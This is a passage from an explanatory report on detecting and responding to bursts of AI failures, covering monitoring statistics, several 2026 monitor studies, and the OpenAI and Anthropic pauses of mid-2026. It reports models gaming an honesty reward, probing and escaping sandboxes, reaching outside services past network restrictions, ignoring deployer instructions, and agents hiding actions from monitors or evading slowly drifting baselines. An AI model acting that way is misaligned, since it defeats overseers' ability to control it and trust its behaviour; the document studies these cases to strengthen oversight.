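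The logarithm of a betting test's capital also has no floor at zero, so a long normal period can delay a later alarm. With ε at 0.5%, suppose the capital doubles at each failure and falls by 0.5% at each success. After a month at B's usual failure rate, the logarithm of the capital would be about −278. If the rate then doubled, the capital would take about 24 days to reach 100. A CUSUM with the same bets would take about ten hours, because it would start from a capital of at least 1. But it would sound a false alarm about every two weeks even if failures were independent, because each reset gives the capital another chance to reach 100 by luck. The proof of Wang and colleagues' average run length applies Ville's inequality to each possible starting time.

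### What tests on AI systems have found

#### A language model with few human labels

Human reviewers can check only a fraction of a model's answers, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the reviewers' labels with labels from a second model. Suppose the second model finds errors in 3% of the unchecked answers. If it finds errors in 4% of the checked answers and reviewers find them in 5%, the method adds the 1-point difference and estimates 4%. The method then calculates a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began, with a chosen probability that the bound holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when this bound exceeds the normal risk by more than a set tolerance.

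The experiment monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. Each step had one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the questions included some the model could not answer, and the average risk crossed its limit at step 280. The method that used both labelled and unlabelled answers raised the alarm at around step 500, and the method that used only human labels raised it at around step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 450, and with a weak second model, at about step 509.

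Most of the delay remained, partly because the method monitors an average over the whole period. If B had worked normally for 30 days and its failure rate then doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the average since the start would take another seven and a half days to reach 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose this average, rather than the current risk that betting tests usually target, to detect lasting decline. The operator could restart the average every week to detect a new fault sooner, but would have to allow for another chance of a false alarm with each restart.

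#### A threshold within one answer

Some monitors follow a single answer or conversation as it develops. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple one, in which another model scores each step for safety and the alarm sounds the first time the score drops below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold much as in the conformal method described earlier, but uses past safe conversations to do so, which limits false alarms instead of misses.

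The researchers compared this simple threshold with sequential tests that learn how the scores of safe and unsafe answers differ at each step. On mathematics problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half of their steps. The sequential tests detected at least as many wrong solutions, but much later. One of them also exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings.

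The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. A scoring model trained for the task detected nearly all harmful answers in one dataset, while a general-purpose one detected fewer than 80% in another. Replacing the mathematics scorer with the answering model's own confidence reduced the detection rate from over 90% to about 50%, with false alarms at about 30% in both cases.

These false-alarm rates are per conversation, so an operator cannot compare them directly with an average run length. If B has 1,000 safe conversations a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means ten interruptions a day.

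#### A group of agents that learn

Normal behavior can also change over time. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to some questions changed during the simulation, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers reduced the agents' answers at each step to a single number and plotted it on a control chart.

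With limits set from steps 100 to 300 and left unchanged, the chart produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps removed most of these alarms. But once a lasting change fills the whole window, the chart treats it as normal. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, and they prove that a hostile agent can avoid detection by changing slowly enough. If B's operator compared each day with the previous 30, a new fault that went undetected for a month would become part of the baseline.

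The plotted numbers are based on the whole run, including data from later steps that would not be available to a live monitor. The simulation therefore shows how the two baselines differ, but not how well either would work in practice.

#### Agents that go wrong during a task

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used CUSUM charts to detect failures within agent runs. A small neural network, trained on successful runs, predicted the next step's text, uncertainty and tool use. The charts added up its prediction errors, and an alarm sounded when any chart crossed the limit. Dubey mostly tested the monitor by injecting faults into runs.

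Across nine sets of runs, the monitor detected between 48% and 100% of loops, where an agent repeats itself, and between 17% and 100% of chains of tool errors. It needed several steps to gather evidence. On an outside collection of 771 failed runs, it detected 51% of failures when at least nine steps remained after the first error, but none when three or fewer remained, which was the case for most failures in that collection.

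That collection also shows that a monitor can rank runs fairly well and still miss most failures. A randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a healthy one 74.5% of the time, but with a 5% false-alarm limit, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites the same problem in PrefixGuard, another agent monitor, which ranked runs well but did not necessarily give useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates. The share of failures detected at an acceptable false-alarm rate is therefore a better basis for choosing a monitor than its ranking score.

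Simple checks did better than the monitor where the correct result could be calculated. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. A program that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged no healthy runs.

#### What each method assumes about dependence

| Method | Assumption | Consequence for B |
|---|---|---|
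| Wang and colleagues | The Hawkes model is right before the change | Allows for clusters, but a poor model causes false alarms |
| Zhang and colleagues | Samples are independent, though the risk may change over time | One failure must not affect the next |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Conversations are exchangeable, with any dependence inside each one | A bad instruction or stale index can invalidate the guarantee |
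| Helm and colleagues | Independent values with a fixed distribution, in the theory | The researchers say their own simulations do not satisfy this |
| Dubey | Healthy runs used to set the limit resemble later ones | Steps in a run may depend on each other, but there is no formal guarantee |

Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free" because it assumes nothing about how the risk changes or how good the second model is, but it does not cover self-exciting failures. None of the four tests on AI systems used a log in which failures spread from one user or session to another, so their false-alarm rates may not hold for B.

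### Late labels

Zhang and colleagues' method deals with scarce labels, but labels can also arrive late. Suppose customers report B's failures within hours, while reviewers confirm the correct replies only at the end of the week. If the betting test processed each outcome as it arrived, an ordinary day's 30 failures would multiply the capital by 2^30, about a billion, before any correct reply reduced it, and the alarm would sound every day.

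To prevent this, the operator should wait long enough for all the replies to be labeled, then process them in the order B sent them. If reviewers take three days, every alarm is delayed by three days. During the wait, the operator could run a faster chart on an automatic detector's flags, but that chart needs its own limit because the detector's mistakes affect the chart's readings.

### Many charts at once

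An operator may want separate charts for each topic, server and model version. With 200 independent charts, each with an average run length of 460 days, there would be a false alarm about every 2.3 days. To return to one false alarm every 460 days overall, each chart would need an average run length 200 times as long. Under Wang and colleagues' bound, this adds log(200) = 5.3 to the limit b. Raising b from 10 to 15.3 would lengthen the detection delay by only about 50%.

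For betting tests, the operator can divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the charts (a Bonferroni correction). *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) does this for several thresholds on one model. With 200 charts and an overall limit of 1%, a chart would have to reach a capital of 20,000 to raise an alarm. The correction holds even when a shared cause affects all the charts.

If the bets are fair given the combined history of all the charts, the operator can also average the capital across the charts and sound the alarm when the average reaches 100. If only one server were failing, its chart would again need a capital of about 20,000 to trigger this alarm. But a bad instruction that moderately raised the capital on every chart could trigger it long before any single chart reached 20,000.

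### Restarting after an update

A new model version can invalidate an alarm's limits. When Dubey set up the monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and used it on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, close to chance, and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked them correctly 88.5% of the time. *Conformal Selective Acting* points out that when a model keeps learning in use, a test calibrated on an old version's scores loses its guarantee after each update.

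The operator can recalibrate the detector without accepting a new failure rate. If B's new version fails on 1% of replies and the operator estimates the baseline from that version's first week, the chart will treat 1% as normal. It is safer to recalibrate the detector on labelled replies from the new version but keep comparing the new version's failure rate with the old version's until somebody decides that the new rate is acceptable.

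Restarting the chart often also discards evidence. The count chart for B, with its limit at 130, takes about a month to detect a rise from 30 to 36 failures a day. If the operator updates B every two weeks and resets the chart each time, the chart will usually miss such a rise. After an update that should not affect failures, such as a new color for the chat window, the operator can leave the chart running.

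Even when the chart has to restart at zero, the Hawkes model should keep its record of recent failures if B's wrong case summaries survive the update. Those summaries can mislead the new version too.

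## Responding to a burst

The right response to a burst depends on its cause. Assistant B's operator rarely knows the cause when an alarm sounds, but can narrow it down by checking what the failed conversations have in common:

| What the operator finds | First response | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Failures began in many conversations just after a change | Undo the change | Errors that B saved in the meantime |
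| Failures follow one another within conversations | Restart those conversations without the wrong replies | Files, notes and payments outside the conversation |
| The failed conversations read the same summaries or messages | Cut off the shared store or channel | Any other route between conversations |
| Failures rise in step with requests | Limit traffic or add reviewers | The risk per reply |
| Nothing obvious | Have people approve each action | Errors that people also miss |
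| The next failure could do severe, lasting harm | Stop the assistant | The cause |

Undoing a change may not be enough if the cause remains. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company restarted from a version saved before this behavior appeared and also changed the training tasks. Without the task changes, the model would probably have picked up the same habits again.

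Emptying a shared channel is also less effective than closing it. After a rebuild erased their message board, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a new one on the first evening of further testing. B's operator should stop B from reading and writing summaries before deleting the bad ones, and should keep a copy of the deleted summaries as evidence.

Limiting traffic can reduce failures by a larger percentage than it reduces traffic. Suppose wrong summaries spread B's failures and stay in the store for a fixed time. Halving traffic halves the baseline rate μ. It also halves the number of customers who encounter each wrong summary, so the branching ratio n falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The mean rate drops 71%, from 1.25 failures an hour to 0.36. If the errors stay within conversations instead, n remains 0.6 and the mean rate only halves.

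Human review also has limits. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Fewer first failures or fewer follow-ups

A response can lower μ, so that fewer clusters begin, or n, so that each cluster is smaller. Correcting a confusing instruction lowers μ. Removing wrong replies from B's conversations, or cutting off the summaries, lowers n. Moving n from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces B's mean rate from 1.25 to 0.71 failures an hour. To get the same mean rate from the baseline alone, the operator would have to cut μ by 43%:

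| | B today | Lower n | Lower μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate μ, per hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.286 |
| Branching ratio n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mean failures per hour | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clusters per day | 12 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Clusters of ten or more failures | About 3 a week | About 1 in 5 months | About 1.7 a week |

The two repairs prevent the same number of failures, but lowering n nearly eliminates the large clusters that overwhelm reviewers.

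Whether reducing μ or n lowers the mean rate more depends on the value of n. Cutting μ by 10% always lowers the mean rate by 10%. Cutting n by 10% lowers it by 4% if n is 0.3, by 13% if n is 0.6, and by 47% if n is 0.9. The two cuts have about the same effect when n is 0.5.

During a burst, only lowering n reduces the number of further failures that recent ones will trigger. At 13:31 on the working day described at the start, B's intensity was 3.17 failures an hour, of which 2.67 came from recent failures. On average, those recent failures would directly trigger 2.67/2 = 1.3 more, for a total of 1.3/0.4 = 3.3 once the failures triggered in turn are included. Correcting a bad instruction at 13:31 would not prevent any of these 3.3 failures. Halving the effect of every failure, past and future, would reduce the total to about one.

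This comparison holds only if the fitted n reflects real triggering. If it reflects a shared cause, removing wrong replies will not help.

### How fast the response has to be

For B, the share of a failure's follow-ups that occur more than t hours after it is exp(−0.8t), counting follow-ups of follow-ups. A response that stops all further follow-ups after 18 minutes prevents 79% of the total. The same response prevents 45% after an hour and only 14% after two and a half hours.

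Two incidents in 2026 had response times in this range. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers by an OpenAI model during a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

The other incident took place at OpenAI on September 20, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, gives OpenAI's timeline. The monitor detected the access after about 15 minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

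OpenAI had already adopted a rule against such delays. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert. If the monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's text leaves it to the staff. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

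When Anthropic's monitor for its own hacking tests detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts somebody. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But staff may not use that ability quickly, as the September incident shows.

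### When a person should take over

Stopping B completely would also stop the 99.5% of its replies that are correct. Yan and colleagues study a less drastic response, in which a supervisor switches a project between two modes. In the autonomous mode, the AI works with almost no checking. In the human-directed mode, the AI makes suggestions, and a person decides what to do and how much effort to put into checking.

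The supervisor in their simulation is a learned policy. Like the models that Yan and colleagues fitted to agent logs, it keeps a fading memory of past incidents over several timescales. The policy uses this memory, the quality of the project and the current mode to choose how urgently to switch. In an example run, it became more likely to take control after incidents in the autonomous mode. During quiet periods under human direction, it checked less and became more likely to hand control back.

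The score adds up the quality of the work and subtracts the costs of operation, checking, switching and unstable results. It has no natural unit, and higher is better:

| Policy | Autonomous start | Human start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without incident memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Autonomy only | −98.1 | n/a |
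| Human direction only | n/a | −96.0 |

The policy without incident memory still received the number of past incidents, but not when they happened. When it started with a human in control, it did worse than never handing over control. However, incident memory did not improve the scores of two other learning methods that Yan and colleagues tried, so its value may depend on how the policy learns. The differences between the learned policy and the single-mode policies are larger than the random variation between simulated runs, but the researchers did not measure how much the scores vary when training is repeated.

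They also raised the fixed cost of human direction from 75% to 125% of its standard value. The share of time under human direction fell from 76.0% to 13.7% when the system started in autonomy. The chance of a burst, defined as three or more incidents within one unit of time, rose from 36.7% to 57.4%. People checked harder during the little time they had control, but total checking still fell by about three-quarters.

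Even nearly constant human direction left bursts in about a third of the runs. In this simulation, checking weakens only the triggered part of the risk, so the baseline still produces 0.6 incidents per unit of time, or 4.8 over a run of eight units, and some of these occur close together by chance.

Yan and colleagues assumed in their simulation that full checking effort removes all triggering and half effort removes half. They cite experiments in which outside feedback helped models repair code, but they did not measure how much a supervisor reduces follow-up errors. The simulated supervisor also learns of every incident immediately, but it controls only the rate of switching, so a takeover happens after a random delay that averages at least a quarter of a time unit. The researchers therefore warn that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

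### When it is safe to resume

Suppose the operator pauses B at 14:31 and sees no failures by 16:30. B sent no replies during those two hours, so the lack of failures is no evidence that it was fixed.

Reopening B to a tenth of its traffic provides some evidence, but slowly. B would send 25 replies an hour, or 50 in two hours. If the operator had repaired nothing and B still failed on 1.3% of replies, as at 13:31, there would be a 52% chance of seeing no failure in those 50. To reject a failure rate of 1.3% with 95% confidence, the operator would need 229 correct replies in a row, which would take about nine hours. Light traffic also makes it less likely that a customer will ask a question that brings up a wrong summary, so the operator should raise traffic in stages and watch for failures at each one.

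Waiting does not fix the problem either. If B pauses for two hours, its wrong replies are still in the conversations and its wrong summaries are still in the store. This differs from the simulation by Yan and colleagues, where the effect of an incident fades with time, so a quiet period lowers the risk. The operator can learn more by looking for failures than by waiting for them, for instance by repeating the failed requests on a test copy of B and searching the store for the wrong refund period.

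A quiet period can also mean that a monitor missed something. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the September incident, it found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route. Mediafax reports that the monitor had rated some of them as less severe than it should have. In some cases the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, and this was taken as a sign that it had not reached an outside service.

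### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their most capable models that summer. In each case they had to decide what to stop and what would justify starting again:

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported in July | A model built for long tasks looked for ways out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) | Internal access to that model | New tests based on the incidents, changes to the model and better monitoring |
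| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with each type of research work cleared separately |
| Anthropic, August | Models gained access to real systems during hacking tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and several weeks of higher-risk reinforcement learning | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and new rules for outside testers |
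| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Attempted break-outs, repairs and no internet access |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

In each of these cases, the companies changed something and then tested it, or required a check before work could restart, rather than relying on a quiet period. The July pause is the clearest example of turning failures into tests. OpenAI found that earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model was told to post a benchmark result only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but followed the benchmark's public instructions instead. OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on such incidents before it restored limited access.

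Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules to finish it.

A pause can cover only a small part of a company's work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August, Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Two weeks later, the company disclosed the pauses in the table, which covered particular tests and training tasks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI also restarted in stages. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behavior from smaller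 runs.

Meeting the August conditions did not prevent the September incident. Before resuming training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to company findings quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used. It found no remaining route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The model involved in the September incident will not return to training.

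Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

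### Harm that nobody can undo

All of these responses come after at least one failure. Nagaraj and Lee, the two Federal Reserve economists, argue that this is too late if the harm is irreversible. They prove that the chance of an eventual catastrophe in that case depends only on the rate at which irreversible events occur, not on the policy for monitoring and intervention. If that rate were 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within five years would be 45%.

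The proof assumes what the paper calls commit-exogeneity, which means that monitoring and intervention do not affect when the irreversible event occurs. For a single agent, it is similarly an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the disagreement is about when they hold.

They hold for some of B's possible failures. If B shows one customer another customer's address, nobody can take the information back. But the operator could delay every payment by an hour to give a reviewer time to cancel it, and a monitor like Anthropic's can block some actions before they run.

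Early failures can also warn of an irreversible one. Suppose that one in 1,000 of B's failures does irreversible harm, and that such a failure is equally likely at any point in a cluster. Earlier failures trigger 60% of all failures at B, so a perfect monitor that ended every cluster after its first failure would prevent 60% of the irreversible ones. The other 40% would come without warning. Early warning is more useful if the worst failures tend to come late, as when a wrong claim about a refund leads to a wrong payment. It can also help when failures share a cause. For example, three wrong prices in ten minutes are a good reason to stop quoting prices.

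To prevent the other 40%, the operator has to limit what B can do. Yan and colleagues agree that restricted permissions and separate environments should come first, with supervision for the remaining risks. In a monograph that is still preliminary, Nagaraj and Lee go further and recommend limiting how many systems depend on the same model.

### Reporting many small failures

Reporting rules that assess incidents one at a time can miss a burst, as the Grok wave illustrated. Gomez and colleagues note that California's SB 53 applies its thresholds to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related ones. Some of those thresholds are very high, such as more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

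The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine technology incidents that have the same root cause. Its thresholds are also much lower. They include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000.

Suppose a bank used B, and one bad instruction led it to refund 2,500 fees of €50 by mistake. Each error is trivial, but together they cost €125,000, which exceeds DORA's financial threshold.

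The bank can add up failures by cause only after someone has found the cause. Until then, it has 2,500 apparently separate mistakes. Gomez and colleagues tested a grouping procedure that uses different time windows for technical, capability and contextual causes. The window matters because wrong summaries can keep causing failures long after the operator has corrected the instruction that produced them.

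Some harms never form a burst. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that requires a distinct incident would miss this, while one that responds to any harm would always be in effect. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. That would detect worsening harm but treat a constantly high level as normal. A fixed maximum would avoid this problem. The Bank of England, for example, requires firms to define in advance how much disruption is intolerable.

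### How a response changes the log

Every response affects the data that the operator will use for the next fit. When Yan and colleagues tripled the strength of triggering in their simulation, the average number of incidents in runs that started from autonomy fell from 5.6 to 5.1, because the policy raised the share of time under human direction from 1% to 74%. An analyst who saw only the incident counts would conclude that the more contagious system was safer.

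The same could happen at B. Suppose the operator pauses B for 30 minutes after every failure, and the effect of each failure continues to fade during the pause. About 63% of direct follow-ups would have occurred in those 30 minutes, so the average number per failure drops from 0.6 to about 0.22. If the log doesn't record the pauses, a fit will give n of about 0.22. The operator might then decide the pauses are unnecessary and end them, and n would return to 0.6.

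To avoid this, the operator can set the intensity to zero during each pause and leave that time out of the integral in the log-likelihood. The fit can then recover the original n only if the kernel has the right shape, because the log has no information about the first half hour after a failure.

Checking more closely after each failure can make independent failures appear to trigger one another. If reviewers normally find half of a system's failures but read every reply for an hour after each one they find, the recorded failure rate will double during that hour.

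Responses also tend to look more effective than they are, because operators act when a burst is at its worst. After the failure at 13:31, B's expected intensity would fall from 3.17 to 2.1 within an hour and to 1.4 within three hours even if nobody responded. The operator should compare the result of a response with this forecast rather than with the peak. For mild failures, the operator could also randomly choose whether to respond immediately or half an hour later, and compare the two groups.

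The log entry for a response should give its start and end times, the alarm that prompted it, what the operator changed and the share of traffic affected. It should also record any change in how closely people or detectors were checking, and where to find copies of anything deleted. Alarms that led to no response need an entry too, because they show how bursts end when nobody intervenes.
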